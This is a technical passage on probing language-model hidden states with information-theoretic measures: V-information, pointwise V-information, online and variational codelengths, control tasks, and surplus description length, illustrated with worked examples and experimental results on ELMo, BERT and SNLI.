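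In practice, experimenters measure the probe's log loss on held-out statements, which gives a much smaller sampling error than the theorem guarantees. If the 90% probe always has a confidence of 0.9, the standard error of its log loss on 600 held-out statements is about 0.04 bits. An estimate from the training data overstates the V-information on average, because the best fit to a sample tends to look better than it is. On held-out data, the trained probe can't beat the best member of the family on average, so for a balanced label, where the V-entropy is known to be 1 bit, the estimate understates the V-information on average.

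### The trained probe and the best member of the family

In the Turkish experiment described earlier, BERT's probe did worse than fastText's because it was further from its best possible performance. V-information for linear probes excludes nonlinear patterns by definition, so a linear probe's failure to extract them is no longer a measurement error. But the trained probe may still do worse than the best linear probe, and that gap is a measurement error.

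For logistic regression the gap is usually manageable, because the training loss has no false minima where training could get stuck. This is not guaranteed for larger families. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) uses V-information to measure how shop listings influence AI agents, and states that with large language models one simply assumes that training has found the best member of the family.

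Finzi and colleagues raise a more basic objection. V limits the computation a predictor may do once it exists, but not the computation needed to find it. The best member of V can therefore be very different from anything that training would produce. In the encrypted message example, suppose that all the messages used the same key and that V contained every predictor that runs quickly. One of these predictors would have the key built into its parameters, so it would decrypt each message and predict the label well. By definition, the encrypted text would then have high V-information, even though nobody could find this predictor without first breaking the code. The example works as Xu and colleagues intend only because they restrict V to language-processing functions, which presumably cannot decrypt anything.

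Estimates of V-information can also change a good deal during training. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) reports estimates for four small language models, including BERT and GPT-2, trained on the SNLI dataset. The task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the researchers measured V-information on held-out pairs of sentences. The estimates were similar for all four models during the first three passes through the training data. By the tenth pass they were at their lowest, but accuracy had declined only slightly from its peak, because the models assigned lower probabilities to the correct answers long before they started to choose wrong ones.

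The sentences and the family stayed the same between the third pass and the tenth, so the decline was entirely an effect of training. Experimenters who report V-information should therefore say when they stopped training and how they chose that point. The amount of training data also matters. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained BERT on random portions of SNLI and found that 80% of the training set gave the same average estimate as all of it. Such a plateau suggests that more data would not help, but it doesn't prove that the model is the best in its family.

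### Pointwise V-information for single facts

V-information is an average over a dataset, whereas claims about what a model knows are often about one fact, for instance that the Danube flows through Vienna. Ethayarajh and colleagues defined a version for single examples. Let g be the best member of V without input and g′ the best member with input. The pointwise V-information of an example with input x and correct label y is

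PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Pointwise V-information measures, in bits, how much the input raises the probability of the correct label. When two labels are balanced, g gives each a probability of 0.5. If g′ gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the pointwise V-information is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 bits. If g′ gives it only 0.2, the pointwise V-information is 1 − 2.32 = −1.32 bits, because the observer would have done better to ignore the input. V-information is the average over all examples. For the 90% probe with a confidence of 0.9, nine examples in ten score 0.85 bits and the tenth scores −2.32, which averages to the 0.531 bits calculated earlier.

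The same probability can give very different scores when the label is not balanced.

| How common the correct label is | Probability g′ gives it | Pointwise V-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.2 | −1.32 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.7 | −0.36 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 3.17 |

In the fourth row, the predictor picks the right answer but the score is negative, so pointwise V-information does not measure whether the predictor was right.

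### What the experiments found

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained two copies of each language model, one on the texts with their labels and one on the labels with an empty text, then computed the score of every held-out example. The inputs were texts, and V was the set of all possible parameter settings of the model. Their results therefore describe how hard a text is for a model whose parameters can all be retrained, not what an existing model's hidden states contain. The same calculation works for a probe on frozen hidden states.

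They used SNLI; MultiNLI, a more varied dataset for the same task; and CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Examples that BERT classified correctly scored higher on average than those it got wrong, by 3.03 bits on SNLI, 2.87 on MultiNLI and 2.45 on CoLA. This is expected, because both the score and the classification depend on the probability of the correct label.

In all three datasets, BERT's answers began to be wrong at a score of around 0.5 bits, which the researchers took as a sign that the scale is comparable across datasets. For SNLI and MultiNLI, however, arithmetic explains much of the agreement. Each has three labels that are about equally common, so g gives each a probability of about one third. The model always chooses a label with a probability above one half, which scores above 0.58 bits, and never chooses a label with a probability below one third,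 which has a negative score. The change from right to wrong therefore has to occur between 0 and 0.58 bits.

Very low scores were useful for finding errors in the data. One SNLI example pairs a description of a laughing woman with the claim that she is not laughing, and labels the claim as following from the description. It scored −7.90 bits, meaning that BERT gave this label a probability of roughly one in 700. The ten lowest-scoring examples in CoLA included "Cynthia chewed", at −3.51 bits, which the dataset labels ungrammatical although the researchers thought it might well be acceptable. A strongly negative score for a supposed fact can therefore mean that the label is wrong rather than that the information is missing.

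A high score can also mislead. The next table gives average scores on SNLI for BERT models trained on altered versions of the text. The highest possible average for three equally common labels is 1.58 bits.

| Input | Second follows from first | Neither | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Both, with the words shuffled | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Second sentence only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
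| First sentence only | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The second sentence alone carries about half the usable information, although nobody can tell whether it follows from the first without seeing the first. The people who wrote the sentences evidently left clues to the label in their choice of words. A probe for truth may also pick up such clues, and V-information counts them in full because it measures how well the family can predict the label, by whatever means.

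In *Pointwise Information Measures as Confidence Estimators in Deep Neural Networks*, Wongso, Ghosh and Motani (2025) applied the measure to image recognition. They found it consistently better than two other pointwise information measures at predicting which of a network's answers were wrong.

### Why a single score depends on the whole dataset

Both g and g′ depend on the whole dataset, since g reflects how common each label is and g′ is the predictor that does best overall. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of "That was great!" as a positive review, which may well score differently among restaurant reviews than among film reviews, even with the same family.

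The exclusive-or example shows this effect. The input a = 1, b = 0 has label 1. When all four inputs are equally likely, the best logistic predictor on a and b gives every label a probability of 0.5, so this example scores 0 bits. Removing the input a = 1, b = 1 from the dataset leaves three cases in which the label equals a + b, so a logistic predictor can get arbitrarily close to certainty. Two of the three labels are 1, so g gives label 1 a probability of two thirds, and the score of the same example approaches 0.58 bits. The score changes even though the input, the label and the family stay the same, and if x were a hidden state, nothing inside the language model would have changed either.

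For the same reason, the average score over part of a dataset is not the V-information of that part. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that if a model were trained on only one class of SNLI, the label would never vary, so the V-information would be zero. The averages in the table above exist only because BERT was trained on all three classes together.

Single scores also depend on the training run. Two neural networks can have the same average log loss but give the same example different probabilities, and the definition does not determine which of them is g′. This made little difference on SNLI, where scores correlated above 0.85 between BERT models with different random starting points and above 0.80 between different language models. On CoLA, where the sentences carry less usable information, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the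 correlations to approach zero for a dataset with no usable information. Single scores are therefore least reliable when the probe extracts little information, which is also when a claim about hidden knowledge would be most in doubt.

Training two copies of a very large model is expensive, so Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, replaced the training with two prompts. One contains a few labelled examples followed by the new input, and the other contains only the labels. They tested this on seven datasets with models of up to 175 billion parameters. Scores obtained with different examples in the prompt had an average correlation of 0.55, and 23% of the correlations were below 0.3. When the number of examples changed, the average correlation was 0.44.

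Their results also show what can happen when the predictor is far from the best in its family. The largest model, a version of GPT-3, judged 72% of the CoLA sentences correctly. Its average score was 1.16 bits on these and −7.68 bits on the others, or about −1.3 bits overall, although true V-information cannot be negative. A trained predictor would have learned to be less confident or, failing that, to ignore the sentence, but a model that only receives a prompt has no such adjustment. Lu and colleagues advise that a single score is less informative than a comparison across many examples. A score of 0.85 bits for the Danube statement is easier to interpret alongside the probe's scores for other statements about rivers and the score from a second probe trained on a different sample.

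## Description-length probing: counting the bits needed to transmit the labels

V-information doesn't measure how many labels it takes to train a good probe. Voita and Titov account for this by changing one rule of the transmission game described earlier. Bob still has the hidden states, but he no longer has the trained probe, so Alice has to send the labels along with whatever he needs to decode them. The codelength is the total number of bits she sends.

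Description-length probing comes from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best explanation of data is its shortest description. Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978 together with a two-part code, as Grünwald and Roos recount in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019). In this code, a sender first transmits a model's parameters, then the labels, encoded with the model's probabilities.

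For neural networks, the first part is very long if she sends the parameters as a computer stores them. A linear probe on a hidden state of 2,560 numbers has 2,561 parameters, counting the offset. At 32 bits each, they take 81,952 bits, whereas 1,000 balanced true/false labels take 1,000 bits without any probe. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) tested two methods that need fewer bits, the variational code and the online code. Voita and Titov adopted both for probes.

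### The variational code

Most of a probe's weights don't need 32 bits of precision. In the variational code, Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior distribution α over the weights. Alice then learns a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that have to be exact and wide for the rest. The codelength is

L_var = KL(β‖α) + E[−Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)], with the average E taken over weights θ drawn from β

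The first term is the number of bits needed to transmit the probe, given by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned distribution β and the prior. The second is the log loss summed over all labels and averaged over probes drawn from β.

Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learned distribution is normal with mean 1. If the learned distribution's standard deviation is 0.1, the weight takes 3.3 bits to transmit. If it is 0.01, the weight takes 6.6 bits, so an extra decimal digit of precision adds about 3.3 bits. A weight whose learned distribution is the same as the prior takes no bits.

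The bits-back argument justifies these code lengths, which look too low because Alice has to send actual numbers. She draws specific weights from β and sends them at high precision, which takes more bits than the formula allows. But she needs random bits to make the draw, and she can use another message as those bits. Once Bob has decoded the labels, he can repeat Alice's training, obtain β and work out which bits led her to these weights. He then has the other message with no further transmission, and subtracting its length from the number of bits used to send the weights leaves the divergence.

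Training minimises the whole codelength, so a weight becomes more precise only if the extra precision saves more bits on the labels than it takes to encode. Voita and Titov used a version with a prior that favours small networks, so training also removes units that the probe doesn't need.

### The online code

The online code never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, its random seed, the training procedure and a series of block boundaries t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with a uniform code, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train a probe on these labels, and because they follow the same procedure from the same seed, they get the same probe. Alice uses it to encode the second block. Bob decodes that block, both retrain on all the labels so far, and they continue in this way until Bob has every label. The codelength is

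L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states), with the sum running from i = 1 to S − 1

where θᵢ stands for the weights after training on the first tᵢ labels. Every block after the first is encoded by a probe that has not yet seen it, so the code adds up held-out losses along the learning curve.

Suppose we label each of 1,000 words as a noun or not a noun, and half are nouns. The block boundaries are 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The last two columns of the table show a control task, in which a coin toss decides each word's label and the word keeps that label whenever it recurs.

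| Block | Labels used for training | Real labels: bits per label | Real labels: total bits | Control: bits per label | Control: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.95 | 190 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.25 | 150 | 0.9 | 540 |
| All | | | 390 | | 930 |

A uniform code would take 1,000 bits in both cases. The real labels take 390, because the probe already predicts fairly well after 100 examples. The control labels take 930, because the probe can save bits only on words it has already been trained on.

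If Bob had had the last probe from the start, the real labels would have taken about 250 bits to send, at 0.25 bits each. The other 140 bits were needed because the probe had to be learned during transmission. Voita and Titov calculate this extra length slightly differently, by training a final probe on all the labels and subtracting its total log loss on those same labels from the online codelength.

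Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved that this difference, averaged over training sets, is at least the description length of the trained parameters, measured against the distribution of parameters that the training procedure produces as the labels vary. The proof needs a condition that can fail when a network underfits or when it memorises its labels so thoroughly that one could read them off the parameters. A linear probe with 2,560 unrestricted weights can memorise 1,000 labels, so it may well fall outside the theorem. Its loss on its own training labels would also be close to zero, so nearly all of the 390 bits would count as the probe's description length.

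The total codelength depends on the training procedure, but not on how one divides it. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, compared retraining from scratch at each boundary with continuous training that keeps replaying old examples. For the same amount of computation, continuous training gave shorter codes on nearly all of their image datasets. They also adjusted the networks' confidence along the way, because networks trained on the first few examples tend to be overconfident, which lengthens the code.

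The same paper gives an example in which codelength distinguishes models that accuracy does not. Each of 100,000 images showed three overlapping handwritten digits, one in red, one in green and one in blue, and the label was always the red digit. Networks that saw only the red channel, red and green, or all three ended up about equally accurate on held-out images, but the codelength was about 430 bits shorter for the network that saw only red. The other networks needed the extra bits during roughly the first 2,000 examples, before they had learned to ignore the irrelevant digits. A probe has to learn something similar, because hidden states contain a lot of information that is irrelevant to any given label.

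Experimenters can also divide the codelength by the number of labels, as Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) do in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They study methods that score how much each input token influenced a model's answer. They use a probe to predict from the highest scores whether the model answered from the supplied text or from memory. They also report mutual information, but add the codelength because mutual information does not penalise complexity and is prone to overfitting.

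### Control tasks and selectivity

Control tasks predate description-length probing. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Their control task assigns each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew the random labels from the same 45 tags as the real ones, with similar frequencies, so "dog" might be labeled an adverb throughout the text.

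A probe can predict a control-task label only by identifying the word from its hidden state and memorising the word's label from training. It can do no better than chance on words not seen in training. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Almost all of its gain over the linear probe was on the random tags, which a probe can learn only by memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and left accuracy on the real tags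 almost unchanged. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify there, and the word alone is a strong clue to its tag, rather than because that layer represents parts of speech better.

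### Real and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a setting Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. The training text contained 950,028 words. The first block was the first 0.1% of the words, and each later block ended about twice as far into the text as the one before it. A uniform code would take about 5,100 kilobits to transmit the tags. Each cell in the table gives the result for the real tags, then the random tags.

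| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Online codelength (kilobits) | Variational codelength (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 1, the accuracies for the real and random tags are less than 6 points apart, but the online codelength is more than five times as long for the random tags, at about 0.55 bits per word compared with about 0.1 for the real ones.

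In the most striking case, layer 0, ELMo gives a word the same vector in every sentence. This is ideal for random tags, which depend only on the word, but not for real tags, which also depend on context. The probe was therefore more accurate on the random tags, even though they took 302 kilobits to transmit and the real tags took 173. The random tags took more because the probe reaches its high accuracy only after it has seen most of the words, and until then Alice has to send bits for each new one. Codelength therefore indicates that ELMo's word vectors encode parts of speech better than random tags, whereas accuracy alone would suggest the opposite.

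With the variational code, the difference also appears in the size of the probe. At layer 1, training reduced the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random tags. Hewitt and Liang had to search for a small probe by hand, whereas here training determines the size automatically.

Even so, the random tags at layer 1 take only about a tenth as many bits as a uniform code, because words recur. Blier and Ollivier instead gave each image of a handwritten digit its own random label. Ordinary training can fit such labels perfectly, but with variational training the codelength converged to that of the uniform code and the weights held no information.

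With Voita and Titov's method, the real tags have their shortest codelength at layer 1, whereas selectivity is higher at layer 2. The shorter code is consistent with Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that words are easier to identify at layer 1, because a probe that can easily recognise words will also learn the real tags from fewer examples. The random tags support this suggestion, since they take 515 kilobits at layer 1 and 717 at layer 2. Codelength measures how much effort a probe needs to predict the tags, but it doesn't show which features the probe uses.

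### Stability across probes, seeds and codes

Voita and Titov tried ten versions of the probe, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten versions, but both codes gave shorter codelengths for the real tags in all ten. The online codelengths for the real tags also hardly changed from one version to another.

| Layer | Online codelength, real tags (kilobits) | Online codelength, random tags (kilobits) |
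|---|---|---|
| 0 | 163–173 | 275–438 |
| 1 | 87–96 | 477–790 |
| 2 | 107–116 | 696–1,016 |

Codelengths for the random tags vary much more across probes. At layer 1 the longest is two thirds longer than the shortest, mainly because small probes are bad at memorising. The ratio between random and real codelengths therefore depends on the probe, even though the ranking doesn't. All ten probes were neural networks of the same general kind, so the experiment does not show that a linear probe would give similar codelengths.

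The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 also changed with the random seed. With one seed, the probe scored 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2, but with another it scored 97.38% and 97.48%. The codelengths for the two layers stayed clearly separate across five seeds.

The agreement between the two codes is surprising given Blier and Ollivier's results. To transmit the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits, they needed 199 kilobits with a uniform code, 22.2 with the variational code and 4.1 with the online code. Voita and Titov suspect that the earlier variational method caused the gap between the last two. If they are right, a long variational codelength may mean that the approximation is poor rather than that the labels are hard to extract. The online code is easier to use because it needs no special probe or loss function, but it requires training the probe repeatedly.

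### Trained and random networks

A second set of experiments compared ELMo with a copy in which random matrices replaced all the weights above layer 0. Mutual information cannot separate two such networks, as explained earlier, and accuracy often separates them only slightly. The next table shows four of the seven tasks, with results for layer 1 of both networks. (Coreference means deciding whether two expressions, such as "the followers" and "they", refer to the same thing.)

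| Task | Accuracy, trained / random (%) | Online codelength, layer 0 (kilobits) | Trained network (kilobits) | Random network (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 462 | 192 | 294 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 / 77.6 | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Grammatical relation | 94.0 / 90.3 | 175 | 74 | 106 |
| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 60 | 51 | 65 |

The trained network has the shorter code in every row. The random network usually still improves on layer 0, because it mixes neighbouring words into each hidden state and so gives the probe some context. Voita and Titov state that this gain from context is at least twice as large for the trained network. That is true of the compression ratio, which is the uniform codelength divided by the actual one. For parts of speech, the ratio rises from 24.5 at layer 0 to 38.5 with the random network and 58.8 with the trained one. The contrast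 is weaker in bits, since the random network saves 168 kilobits over layer 0 and the trained one saves 270.

The online and variational codes do not always agree. For coreference at layer 2, the online code is shorter for the trained network, at 55 kilobits against 65, but the variational code is slightly shorter for the random one, at 54.3 against 56.8. The codes also pick different layers of the trained network as the best for recognising names and for classifying relations between words, although by small margins. A difference of a few per cent between two codelengths is therefore weak evidence, but the fivefold difference between real and random tags is too large to depend on the choice of code.

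### Memorisation and linguistic competence

Selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues asked why one should punish memorisation, since much of linguistic competence, such as knowing words, depends on it. They also thought control tasks were too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The ideal probe for such a task is a lookup table that returns the label a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. This table has no learned parameters, so a low score on a control task does not show that a probe is simple.

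Pimentel and colleagues also rejected one of Hewitt and Liang's examples, in which the less selective probe tended to mislabel words in names as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang saw these errors as a possible sign that the probe combined features in ways the language model did not. Pimentel and colleagues replied that this probe made fewer mistakes overall, so preferring the more selective one would only increase the risk of misreading the representation.

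The point about competence seems to me to confuse two learners, the language model and the probe. A person's memory for words belongs to the person, but the random tags a probe has memorised are stored in the probe's weights, and the language model never encountered them. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know what the model had learned, so it is reasonable to measure how much the probe can memorise on its own.

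Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between an informative representation and a probe that has learned the task. By the identity that Pimentel and colleagues used, a probe can have a low log loss either because the representation has high mutual information with the label or because the probe's shortfall D is small. Zhu and Rudzicz match these two reasons to Hewitt and Liang's two explanations. The identity supports the distinction in principle, but mutual information is the same for every layer that preserves the whole input, so any difference in log loss between such layers must come from D, meaning how easily a probe can learn from each layer.

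Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that selectivity, measured in log loss, has the same error as the gain over a baseline that Pimentel and colleagues prefer, up to terms that do not matter for choosing a probe. When they ranked more than 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish by both criteria, the rank correlations were between 0.09 and 0.16. They call this high agreement because the accuracy and log-loss versions of a single criterion correlated no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. Correlations this low are weak evidence that the two criteria would choose the same probes.

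*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it was the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels is due to the probe alone.

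A probe can memorise labels, but each memorised label adds to the description length. The lookup table has no learned parameters, yet its online codelength is long because it can only guess a word's label the first time the word appears. If the 1,000 words in the worked example include 800 distinct words, any code needs at least 800 bits on average to transmit their random labels. Real tags take fewer bits to transmit because regularities such as word endings and neighbouring words help to predict the tag of a word the probe has never seen.

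### Control tasks for other kinds of label

Another way to deal with memorisation is to test the probe on words it hasn't seen. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) compares accuracy on seen and unseen words, and samples both groups in the same way because unseen words in an ordinary test set tend to be rare. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes how language models count characters, tests only on new words and argues that this makes control tasks unnecessary. A probe can't label new words by memorising its training words, but it can still learn a general rule from the training labels, and the language model may not use that rule.

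*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the standard check and takes a high value to show that the representation encodes the property. That conclusion is too strong, because a control task based on words measures only how well a probe memorises words, and a probe can have high selectivity and still rely on other shortcuts.

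Some researchers combine the two methods. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) calls a probe selective if it compresses the real labels but needs about as many bits as a uniform code, or more, to transmit the control labels. Voita and Titov's probe would fail this test because it compressed the random control labels at layer 1 about tenfold. Whether the test is fair depends on how often the control labels repeat.

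The right control therefore depends on what a probe could memorise. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes on two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a written-out chain of reasoning leads to the right answer. Hidden states from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives all hidden states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves the success rate there but randomises which questions succeed. Against the second control, all 50 probes in the main analysis had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. A perfect ranking would score 0.5 above chance.

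The true/false statements from the invented case would need a similar adjustment. Each statement occurs only once, so if every statement had its own random label, no probe could average less than 1 bit per label on any layer. A useful control would assign the random labels by something that recurs, such as the river or city a statement mentions. A probe that had only learned which rivers tend to appear in true statements would then do well on the control task too.

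## What a codelength depends on: dataset size, label noise and the cost of the probe

The noun labels in the worked example took 390 bits for 1,000 words. If the probe's loss stayed at 0.25 bits per label, 10,000 words would take 2,640 bits, even though the quality of the hidden states would be unchanged. A codelength therefore depends on the size of the dataset as well as on the representation. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) studies this dependence with the loss-data curve, which plots a probe's expected log loss on new examples against the number of labels used to train it.

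Most measures used in probing correspond to a point on this curve or an area under it. Held-out log loss is the curve's height at n, the number of labels available, and accuracy usually follows it. The online codelength is the area under the curve from 0 to n. Training in blocks turns the curve into a staircase, with steps at heights of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.25 bits in the noun example. Mutual information is the label's entropy minus the height that the curve approaches with unlimited labels, provided the probe can represent the true probabilities. If the probe comes from a limited family and training eventually finds the best member, the same subtraction gives V-information.

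### A noisy copy of the label against the raw data

The curves of two representations can cross, and then their ranking depends on dataset size. Whitney and colleagues show this with an extension of the exclusive-or example. Each input is a string of d random bits. A secret d-bit string s picks out some of the positions, and the label is 1 if the input has an odd number of ones in those positions. One representation is a copy of the label that is wrong with probability α, and the other is the raw input.

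Suppose d is 100 and α is 0.1. A predictor can use the noisy copy almost immediately, but its loss can never fall below 0.469 bits per label, the same as for the 90% probe. A predictor that uses the raw input starts out much worse. Each label gives one equation about s, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. A new label takes a full bit unless its input is a sum of earlier inputs, in which case the earlier labels determine it and it takes no bits. At most 100 inputs can be independent in this sense, so an ideal learner never needs more than 100 bits in total, however many labels there are.

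| Labels sent | Codelength, noisy copy (bits) | Codelength, raw input (bits) | Loss on the next label, noisy copy | Loss on the next label, raw input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 50 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 47 | 99 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 213 | 100 | 100 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 469 | 100 | 0.47 | 0 |

The ranking by held-out loss reverses at about 100 labels, but the ranking by codelength reverses only at 213, because the codelength still includes the many bits needed to encode the early labels. Between those two points, the measures rank different representations first.

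These figures assume a learner that can solve the equations. A logistic probe could not do this if s picks out two or more positions, for the same reason that it fails on exclusive-or, so the noisy copy would give the shorter codelength at every dataset size.

In the invented true/false case, the model's answers are also a noisy copy of the labels, correct 70% of the time. With few labels, an experimenter could therefore encode the labels more briefly using the model's output than using its hidden state, even if a probe on the hidden state would do far better with more labels.

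### Label noise makes the codelength grow without limit

The raw input in this example needs only 100 bits because its labels contain no noise. If the representation leaves some uncertainty about the label, each further label takes at least H(Y|R) bits on average, and the codelength grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of the statements at random, which adds 0.286 bits per label to the codelength. Learning to extract the label adds another 140 bits for one layer and 280 bits for another. For 1,000 labels, the codelengths are 426 and 566 bits, so the second is a third longer. For 100,000 labels, they are 28,780 and 28,920 bits, so the second is half a per cent longer. The difference is still 140 bits, but the layers' compression ratios would be almost identical. Compression ratios are therefore not comparable between datasets that differ in size or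 label noise.

### Surplus description length and sample complexity

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the loss a probe has to reach instead of the number of labels. The experimenter chooses a tolerance ε, and a probe solves the task once its expected loss is at most ε. If L(n) is the expected loss after n labels, the surplus description length is

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε), with the sum running over all training-set sizes n

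This is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at height ε. The ε sample complexity is the smallest n at which L(n) ≤ ε.

With a tolerance of 0.3 bits, the noun example has a surplus of 100 × 0.7 + 100 × 0.3 + 200 × 0.1 = 120 bits and a sample complexity of 400 labels. Adding more words changes neither figure unless the loss rises again. With a tolerance of 0.2 bits, the probe's loss is still above the target after 1,000 words, so the experimenter can report only that the surplus is more than 190 bits.

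Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of handwritten digits: the last hidden layer of a network trained on small photographs, the raw pixels, and the eight numbers to which an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input) reduces each image. The tolerance was 0.14 bits. The table shows their results converted to bits.

| Measure | Training labels | Photograph network | Raw pixels | Autoencoder |
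|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss per label | 60 | 1.27 | 2.22 | 1.01 |
| Online codelength | 60 | 177 | 213 | 135 |
| Log loss per label | 31,936 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Online codelength | 31,936 | 3,124 | 7,216 | 7,067 |
| Surplus description length | 31,936 | 376 | 2,650 | over 2,459 |
| Labels needed to reach the tolerance | 31,936 | 3,395 | 31,936 | over 31,936 |

With 60 labels, the autoencoder has the lowest loss and the shortest codelength, although no probe performs well yet. The surplus description length gives only lower bounds at that size, which shows that the data are insufficient. With 31,936 labels, the photograph network is clearly best. The raw pixels now give a lower loss than the autoencoder, but their codelength is still slightly longer because the autoencoder had a lower loss when there were few labels.

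The same reversal occurs when ELMo's layers are probed for parts of speech, the task Voita and Titov used. Layer 0 has the shortest codelength with 461 labelled words, 12% below layer 1, but layer 1 has the shortest with 474,838 words, 43% below layer 0. Layer 1 reaches the tolerance at 237,967 words and layer 2 at 474,838, while layer 0 does not reach it. These counts are coarse because the experiment measured the curve at only a limited number of sizes. Voita and Titov's ranking of the layers therefore holds for a large dataset but might not hold for the few thousand labels of a typical probing experiment.

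Estimating the surplus precisely takes a lot of data. Whitney and colleagues prove an error bound for a procedure that trains on many independent datasets. For curves up to 1,000 labels and losses capped at 1 bit, the procedure would need about 2,100 datasets, or over two million labels, to guarantee an error of at most 50 bits with 95% confidence. In practice, they resampled a single dataset four or eight times.

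The experimenter's choice of tolerance also affects the ranking. In the secret-string example, the noisy copy ranks first with a tolerance of 0.5 bits, but the raw input ranks first with a tolerance of 0.1 bits, which the noisy copy can never reach. The experimenter does have to state the tolerance, however, whereas the size of a dataset is often an accident. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its validation loss as the tolerance. To test whether a hidden state reveals more than the model's output, one could instead use the output's log loss as the tolerance and count the labels a probe needs to match it.

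### What the observer has already seen

Pimentel and Cotterell include the number of labels in their definition of information. Their observer starts with a prior over predictors and updates it with N labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is then the observer's expected log loss on a new label without the representation, minus its expected log loss with the representation. On a plot of loss against the number of labels, this is the gap at N between the curve for guessing from label frequencies alone and the curve for the probe. Adding up the gaps over the whole transmission gives the number of bits that the representation saves.

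In their set-up the gap starts at zero, since the observer cannot yet use the representation. Under standard conditions it approaches the V-information of the observer's family as N grows, or the mutual information if the family contains the true probabilities. In between, it can be negative, because a representation can mislead an observer who has seen only a few examples.

Pimentel and Cotterell measured these curves for parts of speech and grammatical relations in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. On parts of speech, random vectors, one per word, started far below fastText's vectors but came close to them with enough data, most clearly in English, as expected of two representations with the same mutual information. For English grammatical relations with very little data, BERT and two related models gave negative values, while fastText gave positive ones.

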